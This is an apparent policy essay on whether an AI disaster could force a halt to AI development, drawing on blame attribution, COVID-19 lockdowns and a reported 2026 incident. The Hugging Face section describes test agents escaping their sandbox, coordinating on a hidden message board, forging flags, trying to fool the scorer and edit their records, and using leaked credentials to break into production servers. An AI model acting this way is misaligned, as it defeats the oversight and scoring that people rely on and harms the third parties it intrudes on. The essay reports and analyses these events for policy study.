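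The essayist Gwern Branwen, quoted by a commenter on Elmore's essay, argues that the idea of a warning shot is circular. A warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", so people who promise to worry once they see one are only promising to worry once they are convinced. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, threatened some of its users. It couldn't carry out the threats, so people found them funny, and they became a running joke after Microsoft adjusted the chatbot. People will often react to early warnings this way, because they won't fear a system that seems too weak to do harm.

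Elmore's advice is in some tension with the skeptics' tests. She wants the public to know in advance what an AI disaster would mean, but people who have heard many predictions of disaster may not be surprised when one happens. The two are compatible if people know which events would be alarming but don't expect them soon. Elmore was in that position when she first saw ChatGPT.

Elmore disagrees with Wilkinson and colleagues less than the debate over waiting suggests. The Chatham House paper describes its own approach as "second-best" to governments acting before a crisis. Both want people to prepare now, but they focus on different kinds of preparation, and a halt would probably need both kinds. Elmore would prepare the public to understand the disaster and assign blame correctly, while Wilkinson and colleagues would prepare governments to act on it.

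### Growing used to AI incidents

The first premise may be harder to satisfy than it looks, because people can quickly come to see even an unprecedented event as ordinary. On July 22, *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) reported that OpenAI expected attacks like the one on Hugging Face to "become more commonplace" as models improved at hacking. Eight days later, *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the agents had reached four accounts and that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. These statements may all be accurate, and defenders need to know that ordinary security measures could have worked, but they also make the break-in seem less severe and the next one seem less new.

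Near misses can have the same effect inside a company. International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, warning signs appeared two months before the break-in. OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signs of unauthorized behavior by its agents. Safety specialists call the general pattern normalization of deviance. People see that a small failure did no harm, treat the next one as normal, and carry on until several failures coincide.

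People get used to harms especially easily when they grow slowly. Suppose people react to an incident only if it is at least three times as bad as the worst one they remember. If each incident is twice as bad as the last, they never react, even though after ten doublings the harm is more than 1,000 times as great. A single jump to five times the previous worst would alarm them. Harm from police and military robots may grow in the slower way, since each new use is only a little more aggressive than the one before.

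The opposite happens in Jones and Baumgartner's model of friction, where ignored problems add to later pressure. If people forgot each signal before the next arrived, the pressure would never build and the government would never respond fully. A series of small AI incidents could therefore either build pressure for a halt or reduce the alarm that a halt would need.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle which is happening. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October poll, taken months after the break-in, in which 64% of Americans held that view. One poll can't show whether this unease was growing or whether AI incidents had caused it.

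### How large the event would have to be

General unease about AI is different from having been harmed by it. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls from June and September 2026 by the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos. The share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents did not detectably increase, although the Hugging Face break-in happened between the two polls. The victim was a technology company that most people never deal with directly. An equally skillful attack on an airport or hospital would have affected many more people.

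A Russian news summary, АПН's *Что думают американцы о лидерстве в ИИ-гонке* (2026), describes a bipartisan US bill from July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI companies to shut down or limit models that had escaped control. The triggers include at least 10 deaths or more than $100 million in economic damage. Those thresholds are low, but such an order would be a product withdrawal. A general halt to AI development would hurt the protective coalition much more, and would presumably require a much larger event.

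No number of deaths would guarantee a halt. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count and left few lasting international arrangements. Three Mile Island apparently killed nobody, yet it led the nuclear industry to raise its safety standards. The Colonial Pipeline shutdown suggests that interrupting something people use every day may attract more attention than technically impressive damage. An AI disaster would probably have the best chance of meeting the first premise if it stopped an essential service for millions of people within a day or two and the outage lasted too long for them to dismiss as a glitch.

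Waiting for an event that large is itself dangerous. *what convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* dismisses weak signs, such as a model that occasionally writes insecure code, in favor of events that show both impressive abilities and clear misalignment. A system that could cause such an event may also be close to one that people cannot control. The essay also raises the possibility of a threshold that people might pass contentedly without noticing, beyond which catastrophe becomes inevitable.

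Barnett explains how a halt could become harder to enforce in the meantime. Estimates of progress in training methods imply that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train today, in two years developers could train an equally capable one in the same time with about 11,000 of the same chips at the slower rate, or about 28 at the faster one. Inspectors can find a data center with 11,000 chips, but 28 chips would be far easier to hide.

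Once developers have trained a dangerous model, a ban on training no longer removes the danger. The largest freely available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no government can yet prove to another that it has deleted every copy. A halt would then require officials to monitor how people use even small groups of chips. Barnett thinks nobody can say in advance when a halt would become unworkable, and so advises governments to start tracking chips and AI capabilities before they have clear evidence of danger.

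## Who gets blamed after a technological disaster

A disaster can force a halt to AI only if people blame AI for it, and they can usually blame something else. After the WannaCry ransomware spread through British hospitals in 2017, the American and British governments blamed North Korea. But the attackers had used a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, the tool exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and many hospitals had not installed the update that fixed the flaw. All of these explanations are accurate, but each would justify a different response, such as sanctions on North Korea, limits on the software flaws that spy agencies may keep secret, liability for Microsoft, or better maintenance of hospital computers.

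### Why the accepted cause decides the remedy

The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989) that people fight over the cause of a harm because the answer determines who has to stop, change or pay. She sorts causes by whether somebody acted on purpose and whether they intended the result. Earthquake damage is an accident and calls for little more than help for the victims. The usual remedy is punishment for intentional harm, and compensation or stricter rules for negligence, where somebody acted on purpose but carelessly.

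Stone has another category for harm that somebody intends but leaves to a machine or an obedient subordinate to carry out. A bank robbery that a criminal tells an AI agent to commit fits this category well. A break-in by an agent that nobody told to attack the computer is harder to place, because no person intended it but the agent's actions were not random. Companies, prosecutors and campaigners can each describe such an event in the way that suits them.

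People can also blame a complex system, in which so many parts interact that nobody could have foreseen the failure. Stone thought such explanations had little use in politics because they leave nobody to hold responsible. But the sociologist Charles Perrow used one in *Normal Accidents* (1984) to argue that society should abandon nuclear power. He thought the accident at Three Mile Island came from small failures that combined unpredictably, and that nuclear plants would inevitably have more such accidents. A government that blames a careless operator can replace the operator and keep the technology. The case for halting AI needs an explanation more like Perrow's, in which the fault lies in something that every developer shares.

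### When officials escape blame

*Crisis Exploitation* (2009), by Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell, describes the struggle over how to explain a disaster as a framing contest with three positions. Some people play the disaster down as an unfortunate incident, some treat it as a threat to existing policies, which everyone should defend, and others treat it as proof that those policies have failed. Officials and critics are fighting over both who keeps their job and which policies survive, and the results can differ, as when a minister resigns but the policy continues.

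Boin and colleagues compared 15 crises to see what helped officials and what helped their critics. Officials tended to do better when the cause seemed to come from outside, when the public already trusted them, and when an expert commission rather than a parliament investigated. Critics tended to do better when officials had been in power too long to blame their predecessors. The timing of elections also mattered. In March 2004, Spain's government blamed Basque separatists for bombs that killed more than 190 people on Madrid trains. Evidence soon pointed to Islamist extremists, and the governing party lost an election three days after the attack.

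Fifteen well-known crises can't show how often each side wins. But the same conditions probably help companies, which would also prefer a foreign culprit and an investigation by experts they invite.

### The nearest human

When an automated system fails, the company that runs it often has an employee close enough to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and its maker. At Three Mile Island, many people first blamed the operators, who had not realized that a valve was stuck open. The indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close.

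A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test of this idea. On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over if the software failed, but she was looking down, and a television show was playing on her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had stopped putting a second employee in each car. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety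 procedures and Arizona's lax oversight among the contributing factors.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. This fits Elish's theory fairly well, although Vasquez was not watching the road, which was her only task.

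But blaming Vasquez did not save Uber's program. Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests about a week after the crash, and Uber stopped testing everywhere. It closed its Arizona operation in May, resumed small-scale testing on public roads in Pittsburgh in December, and agreed in 2020 to sell the unit to a competitor, Aurora. Self-driving cars in general fared much better. Waymo, Google's sister company, began charging passengers for rides in the Phoenix area less than nine months after Herzberg's death.

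### How the agents broke into Hugging Face

There was no driver to blame for the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of what the public knows about it comes from two accounts published on August 26. One is OpenAI's own, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which came with a longer technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator, produced with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

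OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. To measure the agents' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards it includes for customers. Most of the agents involved in the break-in used an unreleased model that the company had trained to be highly persistent. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

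Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI says its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another. The sandboxes had one shared connection, a program called Artifactory that agents used to install software. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a message there by creating folders whose names other agents could read. More than 50 agents joined this improvised message board within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

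Within about four hours, the agents learned to generate valid flags without solving the tasks. They then read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the flags would have passed, but the agents spent days trying to fool the scorer. They tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack, edit their own records and find out how the scorer worked. Some volunteered to end their runs early so that others could learn from the result.

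The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On July 10, an agent that had reached the internet found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and then run the agents' commands. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and went from controlling one server process to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face found that they had also reached five customer datasets.

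METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. OpenAI's first public statement had described an attempt to get test solutions, and in August the company still called looking up solutions a primary driver. The difference matters because stealing answers is ordinary cheating, while tampering with a scorer and records undermines the tools people use to supervise AI. But Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

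The records also show that one agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" on the board. Several others called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew or disclosed what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| June 27 | OpenAI staff trace suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and decide not to stop it |
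| July 5–7 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that intruders control Artifactory, takes it offline and later resumes testing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown AI agent |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity, then to the link with Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| July 28 | OpenAI says the agents also used four accounts on other services |
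| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports, and METR gives the number of agents |

### Four explanations of one break-in

OpenAI's July 21 announcement led newspapers to report that its AI models had gone rogue, as in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). In August OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and said the agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed". On this view, the basic problem is that developers cannot yet make capable agents reliably do what people intend. OpenAI responded with remedies that all left it in charge of the work: it isolated its tests better, monitored its models' reasoning, trained them to stop when a task is impossible, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

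State officials blamed OpenAI. Fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to the company about the break-in, and the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a model operating without adequate safeguards or oversight. OpenAI's findings support this explanation. In later tests, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The company also found its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It had a version of that system in July but had not applied it to the tests during which the break-in happened.

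MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, blame the way AI companies run experiments. They point out that improperly designed tests also led to attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. Rules on public release would not have prevented these incidents, because the models had not been released. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research, which would cover every developer.

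Other critics reject the talk of rogue AI altogether. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Klonick (2026) argues that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that journalists accepted an industry account that made the agents sound powerful. The technology newsletter Platformer replies that labs can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them, and that the break-in showed both.

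Platformer's position fits the evidence best. The critics are right that better isolation would probably have prevented the attack, and that a company can benefit from making its products sound powerful. But evidence of the agents' abilities also comes from METR, whose staff examined about 1,300 agent transcripts and found hundreds of agents dividing up work that none had managed alone.

| Explanation | What went wrong | Remedy | Effect on AI in general |
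|---|---|---|---|
| An AI went rogue | Developers cannot fully control capable models | Alignment research, monitoring or limits on new models | Could justify a halt |
| A reckless company | OpenAI ignored warnings and left out safeguards | Penalties and court orders | Competitors carry on |
| A badly isolated test | Labs lack sound rules for experiments | Legal standards for testing inside companies | Development continues under supervision |
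| Self-serving hype | Ordinary security failures became a story about powerful AI | Ordinary security rules and more skepticism | Little change |

Only the explanation that blames AI itself could support a halt. It is also the one OpenAI has most reason to prefer in court, because OpenAI looks less negligent if every developer has trouble controlling its models. But that would also make the whole industry look more dangerous. OpenAI's competitors would gain most if people blamed one careless company, just as Waymo could keep operating after the Tempe crash because the fault seemed to lie with Uber.

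Hugging Face was an unusual victim because it makes its money from AI and so had little reason to campaign against the technology. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a public record of everything the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to help the platform's users build defenses, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. In July he said that the company would not sue for the time being and that US law needed to change. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that by September he thought existing cyber laws were probably sufficient. A victim outside the AI industry, such as a hospital or an airport, might have been less forgiving.

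### The lawsuits

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first lawsuit on September 29. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking a California law against knowingly entering computer systems, or causing someone to enter them, without permission. Another California law, in force since January 2026, prevents OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In Stone's terms, legislators had decided in advance that a developer's conduct would not count as an accident just because its AI acted on its own.

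LASST still has to prove its case. Its hacking claim requires proof of knowledge, and OpenAI may say it did not know what the agents were doing at Hugging Face. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST claims OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, and the warnings of May and June will be important to that argument. The ban on the autonomy defense also refers to harm to the plaintiff, but the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The title of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, indicates that LASST wants a court order against further hacking, which is much narrower than an order to stop developing AI.

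California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that the company told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had told the public about only 27. The state accuses OpenAI of deceptive business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security, a classic negligence argument.

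Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI company and the OpenAI foundation. If a court counted each of the 700 agents as a separate violation by both, the penalties would total $3.5 million. That is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, and the court orders could matter much more.

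OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. A company spokesperson also promised to work with the attorney general on safety standards for the entire industry (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI was moving the blame from its own conduct to a technical problem shared by all the major labs, and proposing an industry-wide remedy that would let development continue.

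How a disaster is explained affects which laws apply. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether the main US hacking law can apply to a company whose AI agent acted without human direction. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks Britain's 1990 hacking law may be hard to apply if the fault was negligence in designing or containing an AI system. Parliament might have to create a new offense before courts could punish such negligence as a computer crime.

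### Why AI's role is hard to prove

The developer usually holds the best evidence. Hugging Face knew by July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI's staff made the connection four days later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on another company's service. A less forthcoming developer could have kept this to itself. After OpenAI admitted its role, AI executives demanded more details than it had released (Fortune, 2026). MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that the attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve its records.

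OpenAI also limited the independent investigation, although it gave METR and Redwood over a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice when they needed more data. It defined the period they would cover, could remove non-public information from their report, and excluded its safeguards, its own investigation and the earlier incidents in training from their review. METR could therefore explain the agents' behavior in detail without judging whether OpenAI had been negligent. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst of them.

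An AI attack can also involve so many systems that everyone involved can blame somebody else. The agents in July used two OpenAI models, previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and Hugging Face's software, passwords users had left exposed, and a customer's program on Modal, a cloud computing service. ExploitGym's designers had unintentionally included tasks that nobody could solve. If the models had come from two developers, or a customer had been giving the instructions, a court would have had even more trouble dividing responsibility.

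Foreign attackers can take the blame even when AI's role is clear. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. Because the attackers intended the harm, the obvious remedies were better defenses and action against China, and Anthropic argued that defenders needed capable AI too. People could also have suspected a foreign government of the attack on Hugging Face between July 16 and July 21, 2026. If OpenAI had never found the connection, officials might have treated the break-in as a reason to build more AI for defense.

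## COVID-19 lockdowns and the override of business opposition

In the spring of 2020, governments closed much of the world's economy within weeks. The lockdowns are good evidence that leaders can find the will and the legal power to act quickly, but much weaker evidence that they can overcome business opposition, because most businesses barely resisted at first and some of those that did resist got what they wanted. Some people who expect an AI disaster to force a halt cite the lockdowns as a precedent. They argue that if politicians could shut restaurants, factories and airports to stop a virus, no industry can veto action once the danger is plain.

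### Two months from Wuhan to the world

| Place | Date in 2020 | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, China | January 23 | Sealed off a city of 11 million people |
| Italy | March 9–22 | Told everyone to stay home, then closed most shops, then most factories it considered nonessential |
| California | March 19 | Issued the first statewide stay-at-home order in the United States |
| United Kingdom | March 20–23 | Closed pubs and restaurants, then most shops |
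| India | March 24 | Confined 1.3 billion people to their homes at about four hours' notice |
| New Zealand | March 25 | Closed almost everything except essential services |

Nearly all other US states followed California in issuing stay-at-home orders within two to three weeks, according to *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19*, although Utah only asked people to stay home and Arkansas issued no order. Sweden also relied mainly on voluntary measures.

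Most of these halts were short. Wuhan's lasted 76 days, and every US state had begun to reopen by May 20, 2020. China kept imposing strict local lockdowns until the end of 2022, but few other governments tried to do the same.

### Why most businesses went along

Some businesses resisted from the start. On February 28, the industrialists' association in Bergamo, in northern Italy, released a video called "Bergamo is running" to assure foreign customers that local factories were open. The city soon had one of the worst outbreaks in Europe. When the Italian government moved to close nonessential factories in March, the national employers' federation lobbied to keep more of them open, and the list of exemptions grew so long that unions threatened to strike.

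In Britain and the United States, the large trade groups mostly asked for money. U.S. airlines requested more than $50 billion on March 16, three days before California's stay-at-home order. On March 20, the British government closed pubs and restaurants and announced that it would pay 80% of the wages of workers whose employers kept them on without work. Pub owners who might have fought the closure could then send staff home without dismissing them.

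The US Congress passed its main relief law, the CARES Act, on March 27. It cost about $2 trillion, and the Senate approved it 96 to 0. Its Paycheck Protection Program lent money to small businesses and forgave the loans if they spent most of it on wages. The first $349 billion ran out in 13 days, and Congress added more in April. DeLeo and colleagues describe how small businesses then complained that the program left them too little for rent and other overheads, and Congress loosened the rules in June. These owners were lobbying hard over the terms of their compensation rather than against the lockdowns.

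Opposition to the closures themselves grew from the middle of April. Thousands of people blocked the streets around Michigan's capitol with their cars on April 15. In early May, a Dallas judge jailed a salon owner, Shelley Luther, for reopening, and two days later the governor of Texas eliminated jail as a penalty for breaking his orders. How much relief payments had delayed this opposition is unclear. The Michigan protest came a day before the loan money ran out, and conservative activists, not a trade association, organized it.

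The second round of closures is a better test, because by then owners knew what a lockdown would cost them. In November 2020, Germany closed restaurants, bars, cinemas and gyms despite protests from their owners, and offered them up to 75% of what they had earned in November 2019. So a government could override open opposition from business, at least for a few months, but it paid heavily to do so.

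### How much the orders took from business

Lockdown orders were not a severe test of business power, because in most cases the customers had already gone. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used phone location data to track visits to 2.25 million American businesses between March and mid-May. Visits fell by about 60%, and much of the drop came before most of the orders.

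The two economists needed to separate the effect of the orders from the effect of fear, since a bad outbreak would both frighten customers and prompt officials to act. They compared businesses in the same commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work, when the rules differed across a boundary. For example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under a stay-at-home order, while the neighboring towns of Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa never were. People in all four towns presumably had similar fears about the virus.

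Goolsbee and Syverson concluded that lockdown orders explained around 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall in customer visits, and that the rest came from customers choosing to stay away. A simple comparison of places and weeks with and without orders suggests that the orders cut visits by about half, but the effect shrank to about 7% when they compared only neighbors in the same week.

Other patterns in the data suggest that fear of infection kept customers away more than the orders did. Visits fell further where more people had died. Customers also avoided crowds. At the low point, the busiest stores had lost over 70% of their visits and the quietest about 45%. When some places lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%.

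Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues (2020) found something similar in Scandinavia, using transaction data from a large bank. Denmark and Sweden had comparable outbreaks, but only Denmark imposed major restrictions. Spending fell by about 25% in Sweden and by 4 percentage points more in Denmark.

For the average shop, defeating the order would have brought back only a small part of the lost trade. The owner had little to gain from a fight and, once relief arrived, a good deal to gain from cooperating. But Goolsbee and Syverson estimate that orders closing "nonessential" businesses cut visits to them by about a third, while sending customers toward "essential" ones. Businesses such as Luther's salon therefore had much more to gain from reopening, and it makes sense that they were among the first to rebel.

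The border comparison may understate the effect of government orders. An order in Illinois may also have frightened people in Iowa by showing that officials considered the outbreak serious, and the method can't detect an effect that both sides of the border share. The data also leave out factories, which lose production when they close even if people still want their goods.

Studies of whole economies give the orders a larger role. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, examined economic growth in 42 countries over the first three quarters of 2020. Some of their methods pointed to deaths as an important cause of the slump, but when they followed each country over time, the strictness of the lockdown mattered more. In the simulations of *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic*, closing all nonessential activities raised unemployment by 64% when people's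 fear of infection stayed the same. Governments therefore imposed real costs, though probably more on factories and closed trades than on ordinary shops.

Lockdowns may still have helped against the virus. Syverson points out in an article by his business school, Chicago Booth, that people take precautions for their own sake and give too little weight to the danger of infecting others. An order can make them more careful than they would choose to be.

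### Who escaped closure

No government closed everything, so each had to decide what was essential. In the United States, a federal agency responsible for protecting infrastructure published a list of essential workers on March 19, the same day as California's order. The list was only advice, but many states adopted it. It covered workers at hospitals, farms, power plants, banks and data centers. Nine days later, after lobbying by the firearms industry, the agency added gun shop workers.

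States made their own exceptions. Florida exempted professional wrestling, on the grounds that it produced television for a national audience. Pennsylvania invited businesses to apply for waivers and received more than 42,000 requests. Many companies thus sought exemptions from the lockdown without ever challenging it in principle.

The meat industry obtained the strongest protection. By late April, outbreaks among workers had closed at least a dozen large plants. Tyson Foods warned in newspaper advertisements on April 26 that the food supply chain was breaking. Two days later, President Trump signed an executive order telling the agriculture secretary to keep meat and poultry plants running under federal safety guidance. The order gave companies federal backing against local health officials who wanted to close plants, though it didn't reopen any plant by itself.

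A House of Representatives subcommittee later found that industry lobbyists had sent the government a draft of such an order about a week earlier, and that their warnings of an imminent meat shortage had little basis. It also reported that at least 59,000 workers at the five largest companies caught the virus in the first year of the pandemic, and at least 269 died. The coalition protecting the industry grew stronger even though the virus was spreading inside its plants. After its worst month, the industry had more protection from closure than before, while governments were shutting other industries down.

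Tesla's car factory in Fremont, California, employed about 10,000 people when Alameda County's stay-at-home order took effect on March 17. The sheriff's office said Tesla was not an essential business, but the company kept making cars until March 23. At the end of April, its chief executive, Elon Musk, called stay-at-home orders "fascist". California let manufacturers reopen on May 8, but the county kept its stricter rules. Tesla sued the county the next day, and Musk threatened to move the company's headquarters out of the state.

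On May 11, Musk announced that the factory was running in defiance of the county and asked that, if the police arrested anyone, they arrest only him. The police made no arrests. Trump called for the factory to open, and the county soon accepted a reopening with extra safety measures. Tesla then dropped its lawsuit.

Musk gained only about a week, because the county had already been discussing a reopening on May 18. By then, the county health department had kept one of America's best-known companies closed for seven weeks. But he showed that a large employer could openly break the order without being punished once state and national politicians had begun to favor reopening.

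### Was the pandemic a focusing event?

DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 met only part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, although many commentators called it one. It was rare and harmful, but it was not confined to one place or group, and officials and the public did not learn of it at the same time. Chinese authorities reported a cluster of infections on December 31, 2019, and American health officials had activated their emergency response by January 7. Most of the American public paid little attention until late February or March.

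The pandemic nevertheless dominated politics as completely as any sudden disaster. DeLeo and colleagues counted references to new diseases in the *Congressional Record* and *The New York Times* from 1995 to 2020, and COVID-19 had a far larger effect on both than SARS, Ebola or new strains of influenza. They suggest sorting crises by how fast the harm accumulates and how long it lasts. A crisis that grows fast and continues for months can open several policy windows in succession.

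Congress focused mainly on relief. It passed 11 laws on COVID-19 between March and the autumn of 2020, and none was meant to prevent another pandemic. Legislators were too busy supporting hospitals and households, and for much of that time they could not meet normally.

DeLeo and colleagues expected broader reform once the emergency was over, but little followed. The Biden administration proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, and Congress dropped it from the final bill. By the autumn of 2021, legislators in more than half of US states had reduced the powers of public health officials, so governors and counties may find it harder to order a lockdown in the next pandemic. Countries adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but Wilkinson and colleagues note that its provisions on sharing vaccines and paying for preparedness are missing or not binding.

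Gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly in order to study them, is the most informative case for AI. A laboratory leak remained a possible origin of COVID-19, so the pandemic gave governments a reason to ban the riskiest experiments, even if they doubted that such an experiment had caused it. *Will there be warning shots?* reports that by August 2025 the United States was inclined to stop funding this research, but there was almost no international coordination. The subject had also become more partisan, which may have made a ban less likely than before.

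Soares (2022) argues in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that if governments couldn't agree to ban gain-of-function research after millions of deaths, they won't agree to stop AI research. Few researchers wanted to do gain-of-function work and hardly any money depended on it, while AI research has enormous economic interests behind it.

Several readers objected that one failure proves little, noting that governments transformed airport security after September 11 and fixed the Year 2000 bug before it did much harm. This is a fair objection to treating COVID-19 as proof that governments never learn. But neither example required a government to shut down a profitable industry, so they are weak evidence against Soares's point about economic interests.

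### How an AI halt would differ

Politicians in 2020 feared for their own lives, with good reason. Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, was in intensive care two weeks after he announced the lockdown. *Warning shots a theory* suggests that leaders could come to fear AI in the same way. If so, they might act as fast as they did in 2020. But the danger from COVID-19 was much easier to believe in because the virus was already filling hospitals.

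Fear also kept customers away from businesses, but this part of the precedent may not apply to AI at all. People who avoided a crowded store lowered their own risk of infection. People who fear misaligned AI gain almost no safety by giving up their chatbots, because the systems other people use are just as dangerous to them. Demand for AI would therefore probably hold up, except for products that had harmed their own users. In Goolsbee and Syverson's data, legal restrictions accounted for only about a tenth of the fall in activity. An AI halt would have to rely on the law for nearly all of the reduction, and the companies it restricted would still have willing customers.

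Businesses in 2020 also expected the closures to end soon. In its first guidelines, the federal government asked Americans to change their behavior for 15 days, and it then extended the guidelines to April 30. Such end dates were often wrong, but they made it sensible for a restaurant to borrow money and wait. A halt that lasts until researchers can make AI safe would have no end date. A government could set an expiry date and keep renewing the halt, which might make the industry more willing to accept it, but each renewal would give the industry's lobbyists another chance to end it.

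The virus had no coalition protecting it. It was nobody's product, and business owners wanted it gone because it was ruining the same businesses that the lockdowns closed. A halt to AI would shut down something that is both the source of the danger and the source of its developers' income. The meat plants are a closer parallel to AI than the restaurants are, because the plants' profitable work was itself spreading the disease. In their case, the federal government sided with the industry.

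Compensation might soften business opposition, as it did in 2020, but it would be very expensive. The Paycheck Protection Program lent about $800 billion to millions of businesses before it closed in 2021. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX planned about that much capital spending for 2026 alone. Voters who dislike the industry might also refuse to compensate it for a disaster it caused.

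A government might still support AI companies for other reasons. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that governments can't credibly promise to let an industry fail when the wider economy depends on it. It suggests that American administrations of both parties increasingly see leading AI developers this way, and that help could come as cheap loans or government contracts. Such support would keep the industry operating instead of paying it to stop.

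AI companies would also have a strong claim to be essential. The federal list of essential workers included data center staff in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT existed. Hospitals, banks and the Pentagon now use AI models and could ask for exemptions on the developers' behalf. Barnett lists society's growing dependence on AI as one way governments could lose the ability to restrain it, and rates this dependence as harder to reverse than the companies' political influence.

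A halt could still exempt existing services and ban only the training of more powerful models, as in the plan that Barnett describes. But the same data centers can often run services and train models, so an official who exempted a building to protect a hospital's AI service would also need a way to check what the building's chips were doing. Officials in March 2020 had days to write their lists of essential businesses, and an AI developer would have good reason to ask for the broadest possible wording.

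## Emergency powers, legislative vetoes and the June 2026 shutdown of two AI models

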